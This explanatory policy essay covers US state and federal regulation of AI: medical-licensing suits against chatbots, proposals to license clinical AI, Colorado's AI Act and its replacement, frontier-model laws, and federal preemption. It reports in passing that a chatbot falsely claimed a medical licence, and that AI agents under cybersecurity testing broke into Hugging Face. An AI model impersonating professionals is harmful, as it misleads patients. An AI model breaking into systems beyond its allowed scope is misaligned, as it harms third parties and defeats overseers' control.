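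The company says that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. The law firm Dechert adds that, on the company's argument, a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would matter more in a suit by an injured patient, since the board need not prove injury. The company has a point, because an actor who plays a doctor on television is not practising medicine. But an actor doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms, and an invented licence number makes the disclaimer harder to believe.

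As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the state's request for a preliminary injunction. The most relevant ruling on the platform came in a different case, brought by a Florida mother after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled before the court could decide that question on full evidence, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*.

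Other states could have brought the same case. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) sent a complaint about therapy chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio to attorneys general and mental health licensing boards in all fifty states. Pennsylvania sued almost a year later, after setting up a 12-member task force and a public complaint form for chatbots that pose as professionals. The Shapiro Administration called the lawsuit the first such enforcement action any governor had announced.

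Emilie is an easy case because it claimed a title. A harder case began in California in October 2026, when the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Treating such advice as practising medicine could extend the unlicensed-practice laws to every general-purpose chatbot. But if the laws cover only false claims to a title, a company can avoid them by stopping its chatbot from claiming one while it gives the same advice.

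### Laws against AI therapy

Some legislatures have dealt with mental health separately. In August 2025 Illinois enacted HB 1806, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions on its own. Nevada had restricted AI in mental health care two months earlier, and Tennessee now does too. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists these three along with Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont as of November 2026.

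New York's Senate passed a broader bill in May 2026. Under the version Dechert describes, a chatbot's operator could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine, and violations would cost up to $15,000 a day. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval.

A ban is simpler to enforce than a licensing system because officials do not have to judge each chatbot's quality. But it is hard to say where therapy starts. Someone in Chicago who tells a general-purpose chatbot that she can't sleep and feels hopeless may have much the same conversation as on a therapy app. A ban also gives a system that helps patients no way to earn permission, which the proposals to license AI would provide.

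### Proposals to license the AI itself

Writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Eric Bressman, Ateev Mehrotra, Carmel Shachar and Ariel Stern proposed licensing clinical AI. According to Penn LDI's summary, their plan is modelled on a doctor's career. An AI system would pass tests of defined competencies, then work under supervision in accredited health centres. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow, as it does for surgeons.

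Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA* in April 2026 for systems that act without supervision. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the national medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination. Clinicians would then review its care of a set number of patients in the clinic. The licence would cover only that setting, so the system might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.

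The examination is probably the less demanding part. Leading models have been passing practice versions of the medical licensing examination since 2023, and a written test does not show whether a system will notice that a patient has left something out. Most of the assessment would have to happen during the supervised period.

The third proposal is a bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes state legislation. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators that circulates model bills, has a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. ALEC's drafts become its official policy only if its board approves them. The Cicero bill would give a company a two-year provisional licence, and a full one if its system performed at least as well as human clinicians. A licensed system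 could prescribe drugs other than controlled substances.

The plans differ most on who decides. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board, but suggest that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could test systems before launch while state medical boards handled discipline. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. States would still control matters such as supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage.

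The Cicero draft leaves decisions with the director of the state's licensing division. A new nine-member board, appointed by the governor, would mostly advise. But the director would need the agreement of two thirds of the board to adopt a general rule that materially restricted what licensed AI may do or made it harder to enter the market. The director would also have to show that the rule was the least restrictive way to deal with a proven risk to patients.

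A restriction needs six of the board's nine votes, so any four members could block one. The draft reserves four seats for licensed clinicians, one for the public and four for people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or ethics. The four experts could therefore block a safety rule that every clinician and the public member supported. The drafters chose this threshold so that the four clinicians could not pass a restriction alone to protect their trade, as the Texas Medical Board seemed to do with Teladoc. The draft does much less to stop the AI industry from gaining influence over the board, though it does let the director suspend or revoke an individual company's licence without a vote.

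Bressman and colleagues would base liability on control. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system that had a restricted licence or did high-risk work, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence. Bergman and colleagues put substantial responsibility on the institution that deploys the AI. The Cicero draft would require the licensed company to carry malpractice insurance. During the provisional period, however, it would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse, so patients would have weaker remedies while the system was least proven.

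### One licence, many patients

A clinician's licence is designed for one person who treats a limited number of patients. A doctor who handles 4,000 visits a year and makes a dangerous mistake in one visit out of 10,000 will make one such mistake every two and a half years. A model with the same error rate that handles 5 million consultations a year will make 500, or ten in each state if its patients are spread evenly. Ohio's board would then see at most ten complaints a year, with no sign that they had a common cause.

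Insurance designed for one doctor also fits an AI system badly. The Cicero draft gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable cover, though it says the amount should reflect the number of patients. If one flaw injured 500 people, $3 million would provide $6,000 for each person.

It is also unclear who should hold the licence. One company may build the underlying model, another adapt it for medicine, and a third add tools to it. The Cicero draft licenses the company that operates the clinical service and exempts model development alone. This gives patients one company to hold responsible, but the state would have no direct power over a developer whose flawed model several licensed companies had adopted. Insurance regulators have had the same problem with vendors.

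### Where does a model live?

The nurse compact ties each nurse to the board of the state where she lives, but an AI company has several possible home states and can change most of them cheaply.

Character Technologies is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in California. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment vehicle that bid for its platform was formed in Delaware on November 13, 2026, and that Character.AI named it as the opening bidder a day later. A rule based on the place of incorporation would let a company choose its regulator by filing a form. The location of the servers is just as easy to change. A head office is harder to move, but its location doesn't show where the patients are, and its state may hesitate to discipline a large local employer.

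The Cicero draft in effect makes the first state to grant a full licence the home state. A second state's director must license a company that holds an unrestricted authorisation elsewhere for a similar service unless, among other exceptions, the first state's framework is materially less protective of patients or the company faces discipline. The company normally skips the two-year provisional period. This is close to mutual recognition, and a company would apply first wherever it expected the easiest review. If both states had enacted the same model bill, the second would struggle to call the first's framework less protective, even if the first reviewed companies more leniently. Agarwal and colleagues found that state and federal examiners applying the same banking rules gave the same banks different ratings.

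When patients use AI through a clinic, the clinic's state could be the AI's home state. Bergman and colleagues' licence for one setting would fit this arrangement, because the clinic has an address, licensed staff and patients nearby. Their plan has a federal office do the certifying, but a state could adopt the same idea.

Direct-to-consumer apps need a different substitute. Under the physician compact, one way for a state to qualify as a doctor's state of principal licence is for her to do at least a quarter of her work there. Similarly, an AI company's lead state could be the one with the most users, measured each year. For a national service, that would usually be California, which has not joined the nurse, physician or insurance compacts and would have only about one in nine of the service's users.

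Regulators could instead assign lead states by rotation, as they do with bank examinations, so that a company could not choose its lead state. The other states would have to trust the lead state's testing, and many medical boards have nobody who can test a model. This seems workable only if each patient's state kept the power to bar the system from treating its residents, as Kentucky can bar an Ohio nurse from practising there.

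### A new version every week

Boards can license a nurse for years at a time because her competence changes slowly. Bergman and colleagues propose renewing an AI's licence every year or two, and Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning updated tests annually. If a developer updated its model every week, it would release 52 versions between annual tests. Both plans also call for continued monitoring, which would have to catch any problems that arose between tests or renewals.

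Repeating the supervised period for each version would not be practical. If an update caused one dangerous error in every 1,000 cases, clinicians would need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At 100 cases a day, that would take a month, and the developer would have released four more versions by then.

A regulator could instead freeze the licensed version and require permission for changes, but this would delay improvements and security fixes. Or it could sort updates by risk, testing all of them automatically and requiring a new supervised period only for large changes. The FDA already has a version of this for medical devices. Since late 2022, federal law has let it approve a maker's plan for future changes in advance, so that changes within the plan need no new application.

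The Cicero draft would require a company to keep a fixed copy of each deployed version for two years, so that an auditor could replay a patient's case. The company would also report the system's performance every year, and the director could suspend the licence if the system's safety had declined. But the copying rule excludes components that the company cannot access, such as another developer's large language model. In many products such a component does most of the reasoning, so the auditor would have its instructions but could not rerun it.

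### What losing a licence would cost

A doctor who loses her licence can no longer earn a living from medicine, and the physician compact can extend a suspension to other states where she is licensed. An AI company barred from one state would lose much less. Pennsylvania has about 4 per cent of the country's population, so a company barred there could keep roughly 96 per cent of its market. A state board's sanction would therefore do little damage unless other states acted too.

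Legal trouble can still hurt an AI company badly. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company had also faced lawsuits from several families, so Pennsylvania's suit was probably a small part of the pressure.

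The bankrupt company Character.ai has a buyer for its brand, apps and AI models at over $32 million and promises that the platform will keep operating, according to its December 2 notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It sought to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court approves the sale, Pennsylvania may have to pursue the new owner to change how the characters behave. Regulators don't face this problem with a doctor who loses her licence, because she cannot sell her skills to someone else.

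The strongest joint response came from 42 attorneys general, who moved to block the sale out of concern for the privacy of children's conversations, not over medical licensing.

Regulators might also hesitate to revoke an AI's licence because the effects could be too harsh. If Bergman's rural clinic had no doctor and its regulator withdrew the AI, patients would lose their only nearby care, and a fault in one model could force hundreds of clinics to stop on the same day. Bressman and colleagues would allow milder sanctions, such as probation or an order to add safeguards, with a public database of disciplined models. The Cicero draft requires each company to have a plan for closing down and to transfer patients' data within 72 hours.

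### Where the FDA's authority begins

Broadly, states regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates medical products. Under federal law, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, as long as they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

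Much therefore depends on what the maker intends. A chatbot sold to Ohio patients as a guide to blood-pressure drugs looks like a device. Character Technologies' defence that Emilie was entertainment would also help it argue that its platform was not a device. General-purpose chatbots fall between these cases, because many people use them for medicine even though their makers may not market them for it. According to the Penn LDI summary of Bressman and colleagues' plan, the FDA's approach works best for a single manufacturer's product with a narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions.

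The Cicero draft tries to avoid the FDA's process by describing autonomous AI as a professional service. It compares such services to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, which the FDA has mostly left alone. Systems that already have FDA clearance would qualify for a separate class of licence. But a state cannot change a federal definition by calling software a provider, and the draft itself authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits. Unless Congress or the FDA settled the matter, a company with a state licence would depend on the FDA choosing not to intervene, as Doctronic does in Utah.

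### Who wants a national licence?

GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are lobbying federal officials for a single national licence, arguing that state-by-state approval slows them down. Bergman and Bressman also want a national system, but for a different reason. Bressman says that a patchwork of state policies will serve nobody well, including patients. Bergman would accept federal law overriding state rules only if it sets a real standard. Companies would benefit from a single licence even if its standard were low, so agreeing on a national licence does not settle how strict it should be.

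Bergman advises states not to certify AI's clinical competence themselves. Bressman is more open to state trials but wants states to agree on standards and not let developers set the terms. Utah's trials do not share a pass mark, so even one state is far from having a common standard.

The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that doctors remain responsible for clinical decisions. That position is compatible with a restricted licence under which a clinician supervises the AI and answers for its mistakes, but not with the Cicero draft's highest level of licence, under which an AI treats patients without routine human oversight. Doctors have an economic interest in the AMA's position, but it also means that a medical board can hold someone accountable.

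State medical boards are looking for a common approach to AI in medicine through their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which has formed a workgroup to write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines. The workgroup will concentrate on AI that does clinical work with little or no supervision by a doctor, and will also examine state sandboxes and services sold directly to consumers. Boards would not have to follow its guidelines. Most of their power is over licensed people, so to regulate AI with no doctor involved, they would need either a court to accept Pennsylvania's argument or a legislature to give them new authority.

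## What happened when states wrote general AI laws?

Medical boards have mostly had to apply old licensing laws to AI. In May 2024, Colorado's legislature instead passed a general AI law, SB 24-205, covering jobs, housing, loans and medical care. The law, usually called the Colorado AI Act, never took effect. Legislators postponed it, xAI sued over it, and the state replaced it two years after passing it.

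### Colorado's first attempt

The 2024 act targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats people based on race, sex, age or another protected trait. If a large landlord in Denver used a tool to score rental applicants, the tool's developer would have had to take reasonable care to protect them from discrimination and give the landlord documentation of the tool's data and limits. The landlord would have owed the same duty of care, and would also have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the tool's impact every year, tell applicants about the tool and give rejected applicants a way to appeal.

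Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could agree only to postpone it to June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In March 2026 Polis released a replacement bill, drafted by a policy work group.

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 82 days before the new start date. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including free speech, equal protection and the Commerce Clause. xAI argued that the act would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It pointed out that the act exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April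 24.

Three days later, a magistrate judge granted a pause the parties had jointly requested. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from even opening an investigation into violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement passed in that session, that occur no later than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules.

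The pause protects every company the law covers, not only xAI. As the order is worded, the attorney general also could not act later on a violation that happened during the pause.

### What replaced it

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers a tool whose output "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice.

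The Denver landlord will have to post a notice that it uses such a tool. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the sources of the data. She can correct factual errors, and request a review by a trained person who can reverse the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

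The developer must tell the landlord about the tool's intended uses, known risks and important updates. This partly addresses the problem insurance regulators have had with vendors, because the company that understands the model must inform the company that uses it.

The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessment. If the tool gives Black applicants lower scores even when their records are accurate, correcting errors will not help them. One rejected applicant cannot see the pattern, and the act does not require anyone to look for it. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and a court would divide the fault between landlord and developer. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the act also cancels contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone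 else.

The exemptions are broad. Insurers already covered by Colorado's 2021 statute count as complying. Hospitals, clinics and other organisations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from the main duties except when they make employment decisions, as are their vendors. But the exemption covers a health-care provider only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth practice in Utah is not exempt even if it treats the same patient as an exempt Denver clinic. This limit looks vulnerable under the dormant Commerce Clause because it favours local providers over out-of-state competitors.

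The act also excludes chatbots whose makers do not market them for these decisions and whose terms of use forbid such uses. Grok may qualify, which could make it harder for xAI to show that the new law harms it.

### Writing the rules

The act required the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. His office published a first draft on August 11 and an interim draft on October 6, and it held a hearing on October 26. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the August draft also covers "midstream" developers, companies between the original developer and the final user, so that information reaches everyone who needs it.

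The same draft rules implement a chatbot law that Colorado passed in May 2026, which bars operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The rules refer to what a reasonable user would believe and are meant to separate false claims from role-play, the distinction at issue in Pennsylvania's case over the chatbot psychiatrist Emilie.

The most disputed part of the interim draft is its test for whether a tool has influenced a decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that the draft presumes influence whenever a decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about a person and the outcome matched it. If the landlord's staff looked at each score but judged every application independently, and agreed with the score nine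 times in ten, the draft would presume that the score influenced all of those matching decisions, even if it had changed none of them.

Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence, but the landlord can rebut the presumption with evidence that its staff reviewed substantial information themselves. Without the presumption, the applicant would have to prove what happened in the landlord's office without being able to see its records. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups have asked the state for stronger rules.

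The act takes effect on January 1, but the pause remains. If Weiser adopts final rules on the last permitted day, xAI will have until January 29 to ask for an injunction, and the court will then need time to rule. Starting 14 days after the ruling, a company that commits a first violation it can correct will normally get a notice and 60 days to fix it. With that notice period, the first lawsuit over such a violation could come no sooner than 74 days after the ruling. Weiser's office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

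### Learning or retreat?

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues in its title that the state was improving its law. Some of the timing supports this. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), dates from March, so the new framework did not come from the dispute with xAI in April. Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement.

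But federal pressure had begun before March. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had singled out Colorado's act for criticism. Companies had also been lobbying against the act since it passed. The new law gives individuals clearer rights, but Colorado retreated from trying to find discrimination before it harms people.

Legislators learned which duties they could pass and companies might accept. No company ever had to carry out an impact assessment under the act, so neither those legislators nor other states have results showing whether the assessments reduce discrimination.

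The replacement may produce some evidence, because from January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has given time to correct a violation. Those figures will show how actively the state enforces the law, but not whether fewer people suffer discrimination.

### The same duties in four states

Texas, Connecticut and California have also written broad rules. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bars companies from building or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Unequal results alone do not prove intent, so the Denver tool would probably be lawful in Dallas unless someone designed it to exclude Black tenants.

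Connecticut's act, signed in June 2026, covers hiring tools, companion chatbots, the most powerful models and synthetic content, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Since October, employers there have not been able to use the fact that they relied on an automated system as a defense against discrimination claims. When employers give the advance notice of layoffs that federal law requires, they must also disclose whether AI or other technology contributed to the layoffs. Connecticut separately amended its privacy law in 2025 to cover automated decisions about matters such as loans and housing.

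Even people who write about these laws find it hard to keep up with them. For example, Mills says Colorado's new act requires impact assessments, but it does not.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's rules with California's, which are regulations under the state's consumer privacy law. California's rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data, and they cover only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making. Colorado's rules have no size threshold and also cover nonprofits.

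| Duty | Colorado | Texas | Connecticut | California | Can a company obey all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public notice before use, then an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome | State agencies and health providers must disclose AI use; no general duty on businesses | Fuller disclosure by employers about hiring tools from October 2027 | Detailed notice before use, including the right to opt out | Yes. The duties differ in detail and timing |
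| Impact assessment | None in the 2026 act | None | Required by the privacy law for some automated decisions outside employment | Risk assessment for significant decisions | Yes. Two states ask for more |
| Human review | After a bad outcome, if commercially reasonable | None | Limited right under the privacy law to question some decisions | A way to opt out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Yes. California's right is the strongest |

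Two state laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. None of the laws in the table conflict in this way, though comparing each pair of states on each duty shows a difference in 17 of 18 cases. A company could meet every duty by following the most demanding version of each, or by using separate procedures in each state.

The differences between California's and Colorado's rules still matter. Suppose an employer uses a tool to rank job applications, and a trained recruiter reads each one and has authority to ignore the ranking. California's rules would not apply because a person makes the decision, but Colorado's would if the ranking influenced who got an interview. The employer needs lawyers to work this out and may need two sets of forms.

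Colorado's 2024 act came closest to creating a true conflict. A landlord worried about liability for unequal results might have adjusted scores by race, and a court elsewhere could have treated the adjustment as intentional discrimination. The Justice Department made a similar argument under the federal Constitution. The conflict was never certain, because a landlord could instead have stopped using the tool or removed the data that caused the unequal results. The replacement act eliminated the problem by removing the duty that caused it.

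### How much does the patchwork cost?

Brennen and Goodwin counted laws and bills, and Migineishvili and colleagues cite another count of laws, which grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. These published numbers do not measure conflicts between laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told Colorado that the state's definitions were broader than California's, Connecticut's and those in dozens of privacy laws. That comparison of wording does not show how many companies would have to change what they do.

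Cost estimates are scarcer. Crenshaw rightly complains that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. Such an analysis would help other states too. Anyone has five days after Colorado publishes a proposed rule to request a cost-benefit analysis, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

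In 2025, California's privacy agency estimated that narrowing its draft rules on automated decisions would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, largely because far fewer businesses would have to comply. These estimates depend heavily on how many companies the agency thinks the rules cover, and they describe the cost of only one state's rules. The cost of a patchwork is the extra amount a company pays because a second state's rules differ from the first's. Adding up the full cost of each state's law would exaggerate that amount, because a company that has already listed its automated tools for California does not have to start again for Colorado.

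### Similar rules for the largest developers

States have converged much more in how they regulate the developers of the most powerful models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a way to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

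New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the version legislators had passed, bringing it closer to SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. This difference doesn't create a conflict either, because a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

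California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers are far larger. The threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit probably matters more to them than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, brought back the audits that Newsom had rejected. It requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the same few companies sell the same models in every state, regulators in Ohio or Texas could also learn from an Illinois audit if the results are public.

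According to Mills, California took a different route with SB 813, signed in 2026, which makes it the first state to certify independent organisations that verify AI companies' safety claims. These verifiers could supply the technical staff that state offices lack. But if developers choose and pay them, verifiers will have a reason to be lenient, as state bank examiners were with local banks. To prevent this, California would need to check samples of the verifiers' work in addition to certifying them, as the NAIC's reviewers read insurance examiners' files.

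Because these laws are similar, complying with them costs less, but states learn less from them. A developer that writes a safety framework for California can use it across the whole country. Nobody can then compare developers in states with the law to developers in states without it, because the same companies operate in both.

### How the text spread

Much of the shared language in the general AI laws came from a group of state legislators, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Connecticut senator James Maroney led it, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, helped run it. More than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states took part. They used common terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "consequential decision", and bills in several states closely resembled one another.

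Rodriguez's 2024 bill in Colorado was the group's first big success, and for a while its only one. Maroney's similar bill failed in Connecticut that year. Virginia's legislature passed one like it in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione began with a draft much like Colorado's, then replaced it with the narrower bill that became law.

The group therefore had more success spreading its terms than its duties. Connecticut requires developers to give deployers the information they need to comply, a structure that Mills says mirrors Colorado's. The shared terms make it easier for a company to reuse work done for one state in another. But the states that used Colorado's terms also saw its difficulties, and they adopted the duties that companies resisted least. This happened before any state had results, as one would expect from DellaVigna and Kim's finding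 that laws now spread faster.

### Who enforces these laws?

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new act. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days of work a week. The act is in force for only half of that year, and the department has other consumer-protection staff. Even so, this is very little for a statewide law that covers employers, lenders and landlords.

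Those staff will mostly work from documents. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years, including the version numbers of their tools, so an investigator can find out which version made a decision. The act doesn't give officials the right to test the tool. Texas's attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, data and known limits, but the company supplies that too. In California, the privacy agency and the attorney general both enforce the rules on automated decisions, and the attorney general also enforces SB 53. Developers send their incident reports to the state's emergency services office.

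State AI committees, most of which only advise, add little to this capacity. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees' reports discussed risks briefly and gave more attention to benefits. Their paper also cites research showing that states with such committees are more likely to pass consumer-protection laws on AI.

Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images is much easier to enforce than Colorado's act. An official can type in a request and see whether the tool produces the image, without access to the model or the company's records. Fines reach $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

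The federal judge let Minnesota enforce the ban during xAI's lawsuit mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the ban's enactment to sue. The judge found that the balance of harms favoured the state but did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so the ruling settles little about how far states may regulate what AI systems produce. xAI appealed on the day of the ruling, and the Justice Department had backed its request in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

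The largest case arose from a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that damages only computers may fall outside that part of the law. In September, Newsom had ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which Mills expects to include wider incident reporting that covers such attacks.

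## Could Washington replace the states, and would that close the gaps?

State officials have struggled to check AI systems that companies sell nationwide, but this counts against state oversight only if the alternative would work better. The usual alternative is for Congress to override state AI laws, which it has debated since 2025 without passing anything. Meanwhile, the president has tried to restrain the states without a new statute.

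### A ban with no replacement

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate can pass that kind of bill with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. Even so, senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

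The Senate's vote against the moratorium was a weaker endorsement of state regulation than it looks. The moratorium would have blocked state rules for a decade without creating federal ones, so senators who wanted a strong national law had as much reason to reject it as those who wanted the states to stay in charge.

Supporters of preemption kept trying. Later that month, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed withholding AI-related federal money from states with "burdensome AI regulations". In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, as Alvarez (2025) describes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. That effort failed too, and on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order instead.

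### What the president can do without Congress

An executive order only instructs federal officials, so Trump's had to work against state AI laws through lawsuits, funding and federal agencies.

The December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest state AI laws in court. The task force can ask a court to strike down a law only for violating the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The Supreme Court's pork ruling made the Commerce Clause a weak basis for attacking a law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike. The Justice Department has backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota, but Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on it, and the judge in Minnesota let the state enforce its ban.

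The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the non-construction funds in a federal broadband programme. A state can keep its law and give up the money, so the restriction pressures states without preempting their laws. It could also be challenged, because Congress generally sets the conditions on federal grants. A state that lost money could argue that Congress created the programme to improve internet access and never tied it to AI policy.

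The boldest legal theory came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Under the reasoning outlined in the December order, a state that makes a developer alter truthful output, for example to even out results between racial groups, may be forcing the developer to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids.

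The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has the better argument about the statement itself, which would not bind a court. A judge could still adopt the FTC's reasoning, but Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination and did not order anyone to produce false output. Colorado replaced that act seven weeks before the FTC voted.

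EPIC's director, Alan Butler, makes the same objection to the order as a whole, writing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The administration mainly argues on policy grounds that a "minimally burdensome national standard" should replace fifty conflicting ones. That may be a reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't give the president the power to preempt state laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation, which could be read as conceding that only Congress can preempt state laws, according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). State lawmakers seem undeterred, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that state AI legislation was still increasing.

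### What Washington already supervises

The federal government has begun to check the most powerful models itself. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and the final order expressly rejects mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

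Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

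The Commerce Department took two models off the market for nearly three weeks, which no state could do. Pennsylvania, for example, can at most keep a model away from Pennsylvanians. A licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how thorough the checks are or whether officials apply them equally to every developer.

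The checks are also narrow. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes the June order as a cybersecurity measure. The order does not assign any federal official to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about blood-pressure drugs.

### From a broad override to a narrow one

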